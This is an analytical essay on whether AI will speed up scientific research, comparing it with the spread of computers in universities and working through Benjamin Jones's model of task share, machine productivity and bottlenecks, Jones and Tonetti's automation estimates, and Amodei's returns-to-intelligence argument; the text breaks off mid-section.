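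The universities gained much sooner than the factories did, but a gain of 15 per cent over ten years is only about 1.4 per cent a year. Between 1945 and 1970, the number of calculations a computer could do each second rose about 100,000-fold. People who expect AI to transform science have far larger gains in mind. Blekhman quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicting that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten, which is about ten times the normal pace. The universities show that a new research tool can bring gains quickly, but they are not a precedent for gains that large.

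### A backlog of unsolved problems

Aldighieri and Malpassi attribute the speed with which computers changed science to the fact that scientists already knew what they wanted to calculate. In plasma physics, for example, researchers had written down the governing equations long before they could solve them. Without such problems ready, a new machine would have stood idle while scientists thought of some.

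The reference lists of computer papers support this explanation. Their typical reference was slightly more recent than that of comparable papers, but their oldest was about 1.3 years older. These old references had also tended to go longer with few citations before other scientists took them up. Researchers with computers seem to have gone back to ideas that nobody had been able to use.

Papers and citations are an imperfect measure of progress, though. Citations can shift from one scientist to another without science as a whole gaining anything, so some of the gains at universities that got computers early may have come at the expense of those still waiting. More people also published in calculation-heavy subjects, so some of the extra papers must have come from extra authors. Other scientists cited computer papers more for their methods and concepts than for their findings, so part of the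 quick gain was in ways of working that had yet to produce results.

A university might also have bought a computer as part of a plan to build up physics, and the plan would then explain some of the gains. Aldighieri and Malpassi can't completely rule this out. But they point out that the money for computers often came from equipment grants and manufacturers' donations, and that a subject's gains rose steadily with the amount of calculation it had done before 1945. Extra funding could explain that pattern only if it had also risen with the amount of earlier calculation.

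They conclude that how much a field gains from AI will depend more on whether AI happens to relax its main constraint than on how fast the field adapts. Mathematics, with its long lists of clearly stated open problems, looks like a field that will gain a lot, unlike a yeast laboratory that already lacks the time to test its ideas.

Most other fields are harder to place in advance. Aldighieri and Malpassi could measure the demand for computers by counting the papers that mentioned hand calculation. There is no equally simple way to measure how badly a field needs better hypotheses, and scientists may not notice the shortage.

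### Getting a machine and learning to use it

Getting access to a computer was the biggest delay for university computing, and the last university in the study didn't get its first computer until 1969. A scientist can use a new AI model the day it comes out.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes a delay, but in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say it has probably made adoption only "slightly faster". They think the speedup feels larger because people used to learn about a technology gradually. Someone who bought a computer and a dial-up connection in the 1990s had usually heard about the internet for years and tried it at work first. With AI, people hear about a new use and have to decide straight away whether to adopt it, and most of the time they don't.

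"Slightly" seems too low for science, though it may be right for the general public. Chicago waited five and a half years longer than New York University for the same machine, and papers using computers appeared soon after each installation. For the universities that got computers last, most of the delay came from waiting for access.

Some kinds of AI research are still expensive. Epoch AI's extra attempts on the Erdős problems cost over $220,000, which is more than most mathematicians can afford but only about 1.5 per cent of the price of a UNIVAC I in today's money. Robotic laboratories like Ginkgo's are scarcer than chatbots, and universities may queue for them next.

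Programming was the next obstacle. In the 1970s, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, an economist such as Franco Modigliani, or an assistant, wrote the code, punched it onto cards, waited hours for a mainframe to run it and drew the graphs by hand. New methods spread only as fast as people wrote software for them and young researchers learned to code or found collaborators who could.

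AI systems take instructions in ordinary language and write the software themselves, so they can do some of the work of their own adoption. This is the best reply to the argument that adoption must be slow. A dynamo could not redesign a factory, and an IBM 650 could not teach an economist to program it. An AI agent can convert a laboratory's old data into a usable format, write the code that connects an instrument to a computer, and explain both to a student. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this sort of engineering almost unaided. If the delay in a field consists mostly of such work, the decades that earlier technologies took to spread are a poor guide to how long AI will take.

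But learning to program also taught scientists to notice when a program had gone wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that using an AI tool takes much less competence than understanding it well enough to spot its errors. They found that mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Another group reviewed over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

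Researchers made most of those mistakes in models they built themselves before language models could help, and a good agent might now catch many of them. Kapoor and Narayanan mention two projects that already use AI to look for errors in published papers. Even so, a laboratory that saves months by not learning to program may lose some of that time finding out why its results don't hold up.

### Machines that worked and methods that nobody wanted

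Economists had computers and programmers, but many of their plans failed or took far longer than they expected. In 1948 Wassily Leontief thought that governments would soon be able to use the ENIAC to work out which public works would end a depression. In 1971 Charles Wolf and John Enns, who had both worked at the RAND Corporation, wrote that the next challenge was to use computers to form hypotheses as well as test them. Now, 55 years later, people are trying to do that with AI agents.

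Computers improved enormously around 1980, but the large models of the economy that had most needed them were falling out of favour because other economists rejected the theory behind them. Many applied economists turned instead to quasi-experiments, which compare people who were treated differently because of some accident of policy or geography, and need very little computing.

According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the successful computer-based approaches all had software, data, researchers with the right skills, a way to interest policymakers, and methods that other economists would accept as proper economics. Experimental economics had all of these. Simulation was still not readily accepted, and economists who used a computer to help prove a theorem tended to leave that out of the published paper.

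Like fast computers, AI needs data. In a field without a collection like the protein sequences and structures that AlphaFold2 relied on, somebody has to make the measurements first, and a better model can't speed that up much. Language models partly avoid the problem because they are trained on the scientific literature, but they still can't supply measurements that nobody has made.

AI's effect on science also depends on whether scientists accept what it produces. Mathematicians can check a formal proof, so they can accept one from a machine they distrust. An ecologist has no comparable test for a theory from an AI agent and may reasonably ignore it. Historians still can't fully explain why economists accepted some computer methods and avoided others that were just as feasible, so we can't be confident about which fields will accept AI.

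### Using a chatbot and changing how research is done

Narayanan and Kapoor most stress reorganisation, the delay that David described. In their April 2025 essay, they call building a model *invention* and making products from it *innovation*. Their other two steps, early adoption by users and the adaptation of organisations and laws, make up *diffusion*.

A different factor limits the pace of each stage. Between invention and innovation, it is often reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a food delivery app that works 80 per cent of the time, which nobody would want even though the technology exists. The pace of early adoption depends on how quickly people learn. Adaptation needs many people to agree to change, and in O'Reilly's account it is the "most time-consuming step".

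The later stages can also slow the first. Narayanan argues in his slides that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, people have to use it before it can improve, as with self-driving cars, which took decades. This seems less true where a model can practise alone. It can't practise cell biology without cells, but it can attempt millions of proofs and have Lean check them without waiting for a mathematician to adopt it.

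Narayanan and Kapoor sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion". According to Narayanan's slides, about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. With the same saving, a scientist who used AI for a tenth of a 40-hour week would gain about an hour. The figures show that a technology can be widely used and still change little. However, they date from 2025 or earlier and cover all kinds of work, so scientists today may well be using AI much more.

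In medicine, the American Medical Association found that most doctors were using AI, but this included software that typed up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

A survey of scientists could mislead in the same way. A biologist who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph or fix a graph counts as a user, though she is doing the same research as before. Her research changes if she lets an agent choose next week's experiments, but that may require changes comparable to rebuilding a factory around small motors: robots to run the experiments, a wider stock of chemicals, and a grant that doesn't commit her to experiments she planned three years ago.

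In research published so far, scientists seem to be fitting AI into existing ways of working rather than reorganizing their work around it. Hao and colleagues collected data from six fields for their *Nature* paper. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the team found that papers using AI were more likely than others to solve known problems within existing theories, and less likely to raise new ones.

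Early computer papers, by contrast, cited more unusual combinations of journals than other papers did, by about 21 per cent on one standard measure, and each covered slightly more topics. But computers also drew researchers towards subjects that suited calculation. A field can narrow even while its individual papers range more widely, so the two studies don't directly conflict. Together they suggest that AI may have a less healthy effect than computers did on what scientists work on.

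Neither study shows that the tool made its users successful. Scientists who adopted computers received 4.3 times as many citations over their careers as those who didn't, after adjusting for their field and how much they published. But future adopters were already doing somewhat better before their universities had a computer. If ambitious scientists are also the first to try AI, their success will make it look more useful than it is.

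#### Rules and referees

Regulation hardly delayed the first university computers, because physicists didn't need permission to invert a matrix. AI systems propose drugs and other things that people will eventually use, so their output is subject to rules that didn't apply to tables of numbers. New drugs, for example, must go through clinical trials, a kind of delay that early scientific computing mostly avoided.

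*AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, argues that publishing is also becoming slower and more expensive because publishers need so much human effort to check AI-generated papers. Scientists who save a week on writing a paper may then wait a week longer for a referee.

#### Does a slow start show that AI is normal?

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is reasonable, because AI will probably go through all of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages of how technologies spread, but the stages don't have to take as long as they did before.

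Turning a model into a product mostly means writing and testing software, which AI can increasingly do. AI can also help teach people to use the product. Adaptation is harder to speed up, because it depends on the agreement of people who may have good reasons to refuse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect radiology to keep growing for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular task.

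Universities had to change fairly little to adopt computing. A university could set up one shared computing centre for the physicists who wanted to use it, while the historians carried on as before. Scientists who use AI to analyse data or prove theorems are in much the same position. Those who want it to run a laboratory or bring a drug to patients need many more people to change how they work, so David's factories are a better guide for them.

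### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even rapid adoption might do harm. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress was constant or slowing by the available measures.

Kapoor and Narayanan give several kinds of evidence for this. The number of papers that redirect their field has stayed about the same while the total number of papers has soared. When researchers asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, the scientists rated the later ones about as highly as the earlier ones, even though science had gained far more money and people. In 1970, 90 per cent of the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only about half were. Kapoor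 and Narayanan admit that each measure has faults. For example, the measure of whether a paper redirects its field relies on citation patterns, and it does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

One explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers. When there are too many, readers stick to already famous work, and authors learn that an unfamiliar idea will probably go unnoticed. Kapoor and Narayanan compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a motorway when the queue is at the toll booth.

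The paradox is hard to interpret because it covers the whole period in which computers spread through science. Computers clearly helped physicists at American universities, but overall progress did not visibly speed up. Perhaps the gains were too small and concentrated to show, or perhaps discoveries were getting harder and computers made up for it. If discoveries keep getting harder, AI could also do a great deal of good without visibly speeding up progress.

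The toll booth argument is strongest if AI mainly helps people write, and weaker if it helps them read, check and choose, since those tasks are the bottleneck. A biologist could cope more easily with a thousand new papers a month if an agent picked out the three that bore on her problem. But universities count papers when hiring, so scientists have a stronger reason to use AI to write another paper than to read other people's.

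Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that accurate predictions can keep a bad theory in use. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions well, because they could correct any mismatch by adding another small circle to a planet's path. The rival theory, with the sun at the centre, was no more accurate at first, but it was much simpler. A learned model can fit the data without a simple theory. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained one on 10 million planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

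Scientists might then have less reason to look for the law. But they can study a learned model and experiment on it far more easily than on the sky, and a model that predicts well at least shows there is a pattern to explain.

Their last worry is what happens after somebody answers the questions. As a graduate student, the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the most important theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject and advised their students to avoid it, because they thought he was answering all the interesting questions. Thurston thought interesting questions remained. But his papers were hard to understand, and mathematicians got credit for proving theorems, so few people wanted to spend years on a subject whose most famous theorems were already proved.

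An AI company that releases hundreds of proofs in a day could do the same to many subjects at once. The damage would be greatest in pure mathematics, where people mostly want understanding. A meteorologist with a better forecast, or an engineer with a better battery material, can use it straight away and leave the explanation for later.

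## Doing the same research tasks faster versus doing more of them

Once a laboratory has AI systems, knows how to use them and can check what they produce, how much faster its research goes depends on whether the AI speeds up work that machines already did or takes over work from people. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, models the two effects separately. Another economist, Charles Jones, pointed out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and Benjamin Jones's model puts numbers on that point.

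### Task share, machine productivity and bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones treats a research project as a set of tasks, from choosing a question to writing up the results. People could do any of these tasks, and machines do some. The machines include telescopes, centrifuges and ordinary computers as well as AI. For a given budget, the rate of progress depends on three quantities.

*Task share*, γ, is the fraction of the tasks that machines perform.

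*Machine productivity*, M, is how much machines accomplish, per unit of input, at the tasks they already perform.

*Bottleneck strength*, θ, describes how much a slow task holds back the rest. The lower θ is, the stronger the bottlenecks.

A task counts towards γ only if a machine does it more cheaply than a person would. Suppose a postdoc paid $50 an hour correctly classifies ten compounds an hour, or $5 per compound. An agent that costs $1 per compound but gets only one in ten right costs $10 per correct answer, so the laboratory should keep the postdoc. By this standard, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had not taken over deciding when to abandon an idea, because they did it cheaply but too badly to replace a researcher.

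θ sets the kind of average that turns the output of separate tasks into overall progress:

progress = [average of (task output)^θ]^(1/θ)

Take two equally important tasks that each start with an output of 1, and let a machine raise one of them to 1,000.

| θ | Kind of average | Progress before | Progress after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 1 | 500.5 |
| 0 | Geometric | 1 | 31.6 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1 | 2.0 |

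With θ = −1, progress could never go above 2 however good the machine became, because the other task would be as slow as before.

### Which quantity computers raised

Benjamin Jones's model suggests that computing mostly raised M at a narrow set of tasks, while delegated choice raises γ. This is an interpretation, since Jones doesn't apply the model to the difference between specified calculation and delegated choice.

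When crystallographers moved their sums from printed strips of numbers to EDSAC, a machine took over a task from people, so γ rose a little. EDSAC II and the IBM 7090 then did the same kind of sum faster, which raised M but not γ. Decades of better chips mostly did the same. An agent that picks the next drug to test takes over a decision that a biologist would have made, so γ rises again. If this interpretation is right, the history of computing is mainly evidence about M, and people who use it to predict the effects of AI agents are using evidence about M to predict the effects of a change in γ.

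This interpretation simplifies the roles of both computers and AI. Computers also took over drawing graphs and searching library catalogues. AI can also raise M, as it may have done at Ginkgo, where GPT-5 did a job that ordinary optimisation software could also have attempted.

The share of the work a machine has taken over also depends on the goal. AlphaFold2 does most of what is needed to find a protein's shape, but that is only one of many tasks in developing a cancer drug. *AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared a researcher to someone walking down a corridor of closed doors, many of which open onto broom closets. DeepMind's GNoME program labeled many doors at once by suggesting about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew, but somebody still has to make each material and find out whether it is useful.

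### What the numbers look like

About two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on people. For his main examples, Benjamin Jones assumes that the other third pays for machine tasks, though he notes that much of it really pays for buildings and materials. He also takes θ = −1. If some tasks then become so productive that they cost practically nothing, his formula reduces to

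speed-up = 1 / u²

where u is the share of the original budget that went on all the other tasks.

| Tasks that become practically free | u | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All existing machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |

The first row is the most realistic version of "the same tasks, faster", because AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a building. Unlimited intelligence applied only to work that machines already do would make research 44 per cent faster.

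The formula has a square because the laboratory gains twice. In the second row, the machine tasks no longer delay the work, which by itself makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The third of the budget that used to pay for those tasks can now pay for more people, so the human tasks also go 1.5 times as fast. Together, the two gains make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

Jones calls AI "transformative" if it speeds up progress tenfold, the low end of estimates of how much the industrial revolution raised economic growth. That requires u to fall to about 0.32, so machines would have to take over roughly half of what researchers now do. He applies this to Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and concludes that no number of geniuses will speed up a field tenfold if more than about half of its human tasks can't be done on a computer.

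Nobody will have unlimited machines, so it also matters how good they are at the tasks they take over. If machines start with half of all tasks, Jones's formula gives these speed-ups:

| Human tasks that machines take over | M unchanged | M 10 times higher | M 100 times higher | M unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
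| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Neither making machines faster at their present research tasks nor giving them more tasks achieves much alone. If machines took on 90 per cent of the tasks researchers now do, but were no better at them than at their present ones, the pace of research would only double. If machines were barely worth using, spreading them to every task would achieve nothing, since each new task would cost as much as before.

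The speed-up of 225 in the bottom right corner of the table is less attainable than it looks, because it assumes that telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely productive along with the AI. If AI perfects only half of the machine tasks while taking over 90 per cent of the human ones, the equipment it can't improve still accounts for a sixth of the original budget, so u is 1/6 + 1/15 and the speed-up is about 18. A tenfold gain would then require AI to take over nearly 80 per cent of the human tasks, so "roughly half" is too optimistic for a field with a lot of equipment. It may be about right for pure mathematics, which needs hardly any.

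Smaller gains would still matter. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, a factor of about 1.44 as in the first table, people would be some 50 times better off after 150 years.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers know the first of the laboratory's two gains as *Amdahl's law*, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a program spends a fraction p of its running time on certain steps, and somebody makes those steps s times faster, the whole program runs

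1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast. If the steps took a third of the time, the program can never run more than 1.5 times as fast, even if they become instant. Duraisamy's calculation about speeding up 40 per cent of the work is an instance of the same law.

Benjamin Jones cites Amdahl's law as a case where θ is exactly −1, because the speed of the whole program is a harmonic average of the speeds of its parts. Unlike his laboratory, a program can't use the time saved to add workers, so it gets only the first factor of 1.5. The same is true of a laboratory that can't find more trained biologists, even with money to pay them. The speed-ups in the tables are therefore upper estimates for fields where skilled people are scarce.

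### Does the history of computing show strong bottlenecks?

The numbers depend heavily on θ, and one of Jones's arguments for a low value comes from computing. He says that inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. He concludes that this "strongly points at low θ", meaning that other tasks are limiting progress in economics.

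The conclusion follows only if arithmetic used to take up a large part of economists' budgets. At θ = 0, progress speeds up by a factor equal to the task's improvement raised to the power of its share of spending. If arithmetic took 5 per cent of spending and became a billion times faster, progress would speed up by a factor of 1,000,000,000^0.05, or about 2.8. At θ = −1, the factor would be 1.1.

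| Share of spending on arithmetic | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0 | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 50 million | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 200 million | 63 | 1.6 |

Economics clearly did not speed up 50 million times, so the history rules out the possibility that very fast arithmetic can simply substitute for everything else. But nobody can measure progress in economics well enough to tell a 1.1-fold speedup from a 2.8-fold one, especially over decades in which the number of economists, their data and their questions all changed. Both values of θ predict slow progress when the task that got faster was a small part of the work.

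Fields where calculation was a larger part of the work should give a better test. Aldighieri and Malpassi's largest estimates, for the subjects that had calculated most, imply about twice as many citations in total. Computers became roughly 100,000 times faster over the period. With θ = 0, that would make progress 1.8 times as fast if calculation took 5 per cent of spending, and ten times as fast if it took 20 per cent. A doubling is close to the first figure but far below the second. Nobody can say which comparison is right until historians find out what share of those departments' spending went on calculation, and citations are a poor measure of progress anyway.

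The change in computers' share of spending is more informative. At θ = 0, a task's share of spending stays the same however cheap it gets, because people use proportionately more of it. With stronger bottlenecks, the share falls. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford examined this for the whole American business sector in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), which they mark as preliminary. The share of income that businesses paid for computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent, while computing power grew enormously. Businesses also moved more tasks onto computers after 2000, which should have pushed the share up. This is decent evidence that θ is below zero in the economy as a whole. Nobody seems to have published the same series for research budgets.

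#### Evidence from teams of people

The most direct estimate of θ in research comes from Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who in 2019 studied how the success of papers and patents depended on the people in each team. θ is high if a strong member can make up for a weak one, and low if the weak member holds the team back. They found θ below zero in every one of hundreds of fields, typically about −1.

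That is a better reason for using −1 than the matrix argument. But Ahmadpoor and Jones compared people only with other people. A laboratory may find it easier to work around a weak program than a weak colleague, or harder, if nobody notices the program's mistakes. That uncertainty is a reason to see how much the results change with θ. Jones and Tonetti's preferred setting for the whole economy corresponds to a θ of about −2.3.

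| θ | M unlimited, no new tasks | And 25% of human tasks | And 90% of human tasks | Human tasks machines must take over for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 | 53% |
| −2.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 48 | 70% |

The figures for 90 per cent differ by a factor of 70, so no single figure deserves much weight. The first column of results varies far less. Across the whole range of θ, perfecting the tasks machines already do speeds up research by about 1.8 to 3.4 times. Any larger speedup requires machines to take over tasks that people do now.

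#### When ideas get harder to find

Economics might also have failed to speed up because its questions got harder. Benjamin Jones's model allows for this with another quantity, φ, which describes how past progress affects the difficulty of the next step. He cites evidence from economic growth and computer chips that sustaining the same percentage growth takes more and more research. Jones and Tonetti use a value of φ at which doubling the stock of ideas makes the next 1 per cent gain eight times as hard.

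With that value, a tool that made research ten times as productive would at first make ideas grow ten times as fast. If nothing else changed, growth would return to its old rate once the stock of ideas had slightly more than doubled. Computers could therefore have helped economists a great deal without causing a lasting acceleration, so we could not infer anything about bottlenecks from its absence. By the same reasoning, AI would produce a burst of progress that fades unless the tools keep improving.

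#### New tools make new work

γ can also fail to rise when machines take over tasks, because the list of tasks may grow. Benjamin Jones credits this point to the economist Bronwyn Hall, who discussed his paper in a published comment (Hall (2025), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development"*). Computers vastly improved some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work there, and new tools may call for new human tasks.

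Suppose a project has ten tasks, and machines do five. An agent takes over three more, which raises γ from 50 to 80 per cent. But people now have to prepare data for the agent, supervise it, check its citations and rerun its analyses. With these four new tasks, machines do eight out of 14, and γ falls to 57 per cent. Something like this happened to Kendrew, whose faster computer made it worth measuring a quarter of a million spots on film. It is also happening to the mathematicians who now have hundreds of AI-written manuscripts to read.

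The new tasks may also be automated. An agent can check citations, and software eventually took over much of the measuring in crystallography. Hall's point is strongest when each generation of tools creates human work faster than the next generation removes it.

Measuring γ would settle some of this, and Benjamin Jones suggests using AI benchmarks to do it. PaperBench, for instance, divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best system scored 21 per cent in 2025, but that is probably well out of date, because agents did so much engineering unaided in 2026. A benchmark score is also usually an arithmetic average, so success in one task offsets failure in another. An agent that gets nine of a project's ten steps right scores 90 per cent, even though the one failure may leave it without a publishable result.

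### What happened when machines took over more of the economy

Economists can't yet observe a large rise in γ in research, but γ has been rising in the economy for a long time. Jones and Tonetti ask how much of America's growth since 1950 depended on that rise.

They first needed to know which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, but no record of this existed. They considered hiring research assistants to compile one, but instead used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports.

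1. The tool lists tasks that are essential to an industry, that already existed in 1950, and that people could in principle do.
2. It estimates how far businesses had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals.
3. Jones and Tonetti average the estimates, counting every task equally.

By this measure, machines did about 33 per cent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people were still doing.

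Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official figures on output, wages and capital. They also assumed that businesses tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs next. They concluded that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

Then they imagine that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. In that case, at least 87 per cent of the growth in business productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023 disappears. Productivity actually grew by 1.2 per cent a year, to about 2.4 times its 1950 level. Without further automation, it would have risen by only about 12 per cent in total.

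The explanation is the same as in Benjamin Jones's laboratory. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks make up a shrinking share of the total cost, so further improvement matters less. In the imagined economy, the share of income going to machines and other capital falls almost to zero.

A business hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because performance on the task then improves as fast as machines do. If this holds for research, a laboratory that hands a decision to an agent may see little benefit in the first year, and its early results will be a poor guide to later ones. It also means that the fast improvement of computers matters for AI agents, since a decision that moves from a person to a machine can start to improve at something like that rate.

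#### How solid is the 87 per cent?

The figure rests on ChatGPT's estimates for factories and shops in 1950. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would probably change, which they have. In January, freezing automation removed "essentially all" of the growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a webinar the two gave in February, puts automation's contribution at "around half". By March it was 87 per cent.

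In their own checks, the estimated loss varies widely. It falls to 57 per cent with stronger bottlenecks than they prefer and rises to 134 per cent with weaker ones, which means that productivity would have fallen. If ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation is twice the true rate, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1, and they give no figure for the loss in that case. The printed instructions to ChatGPT also mistakenly refer to the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task in making cars.

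The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. In any model with strong bottlenecks and fast-improving machines, extending machines to new tasks will matter a great deal. But that conclusion comes largely from assuming strong bottlenecks, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

#### Growth after 2026

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to simulate the future, with automation speeding up the production of both goods and ideas, and new ideas speeding up automation. They consider two cases.

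| | Past patterns continue | The whole economy resembles the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Later | Still accelerating slowly | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |

Infinite income is impossible, but the mathematics produces it when growth keeps raising its own rate and nothing in the model stops it. In the second case, this happens only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If people always have to do some of them, growth eventually slows to roughly the rate at which people improve.

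The second case is a hypothetical rather than a forecast. It starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent a year, against about 2 per cent in the historical record. The first case fits the argument from precedent, with incomes in 2060 only 13 per cent above the old trend. But it assumes that AI will automate tasks at the pace of earlier machines, which is the point in dispute.

To show the strength of bottlenecks, Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at a third of the economy's work, roughly all the thinking that people do at computers. Output would rise by only 18 per cent. At θ = −1 it would rise by 50 per cent, which is Amdahl's limit of 1.5. These figures are lower than Benjamin Jones's 2.25 partly because the calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs, so office workers whose tasks are taken over by machines do no other work.

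### The critics' case

Coey argues that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, whose parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. He objects that new ideas in the model improve machines in general, whereas companies would direct their efforts at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI that improve AI, and no "digital workers", which firms could copy much faster than they could train people. Finally, either a person or a machine does each task, so the model leaves out a scientist who does her own work better with an AI assistant.

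The first objection is weaker than it looks, because companies have always had good reason to remove their bottlenecks, and the record since 1950 already includes their efforts. AI would have to make bottlenecks easier to remove, not just give companies more reason to remove them. Coey thinks it may, by helping scientists combine earlier work and explore hypotheses more efficiently, which would change numbers that Jones and Tonetti hold fixed. The point about assistants seems right, and it matters for research because agents and scientists often share a task.

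The blogger behind Bayesian Investor disputes the pace of automation instead. In the fastest case in a later version of the paper, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30 per cent. Jones and Tonetti's data show a long tail of tasks that machines take over slowly. But the data end between 2017 and 2023, and the blogger thinks AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others. The effects were still too small by 2023 to appear in the data. Once machines do all the work that growth needs, the strength of the bottlenecks between people and machines no longer matters, and energy or materials limit growth.

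The argument about the data is fair, because a record that ends in 2023 contains almost no work by AI agents and so can't show whether they have broken the trend. But the blogger's forecast also depends on robots doing general physical work as well as people by about 2030, and the evidence for that is weaker. Much of it is that AI systems are completing longer and longer tasks on computers, plus a claim that physical work will follow the same pattern.

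Jones and Tonetti expect that people will probably still be helping confused patients through the night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for decades. Robots in a cell biology laboratory need to do much less than that, and Ginkgo's robots already mix and measure thousands of recipes. If laboratories automate before hospitals do, research could speed up well before the economy does. Jones and Tonetti's model can't show this case, because it assumes that ideas are produced from the same goods as everything else and that both are automated at the same rate.

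## Experiments, trials and the value of choosing them well

Yeast needs days to grow, mice need months to develop a disease, and a patient with scarred lungs may have to take a drug for a year before doctors can tell whether it works. A robot can start these experiments at any hour, but they still take just as long to finish.

Some experiments are slow because a natural process takes time, and others because the resources they need are scarce. A laboratory can grow a thousand dishes of cells in the same week it takes to grow one, so an AI system with a thousand ideas could test them all without a longer wait. But a particle accelerator can serve only a few projects at once, and the patients with a rare disease can fill only a few trials. When resources are this limited, having a thousand good ideas mostly lengthens the queue.

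### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years depends on how far intelligence can get past such delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he starts from the economic idea of marginal returns. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei suggests asking how much a task would gain from more intelligence, given everything else the task needs.

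Dario Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that would still limit it.

| Limit | One of Amodei's examples |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
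| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first. He thinks that over time intelligence "routes around" most of them, and that only physical laws are absolute. For example, AI might find a way to learn from cells what now requires live animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator.

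He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and it is often a tool, such as the gene editor CRISPR or a new kind of microscope. He gives four reasons for thinking that such discoveries could be made at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which is some evidence that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck. But a scientist who makes one famous discovery also gets money, equipment and excellent students, which help with the next.

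Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is Amodei's best reason, because better thinking might have shortened the delay. But biologists spent some of that time waiting for data. The DNA between the repeats often comes from viruses, and biologists could recognise it only after they had sequenced enough viruses to compare.

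Successful projects were often small and looked unpromising, which suggests that money wasn't the main obstacle. But people remember the small projects that worked, so separating ingenuity from luck would require counting the ones that failed too.

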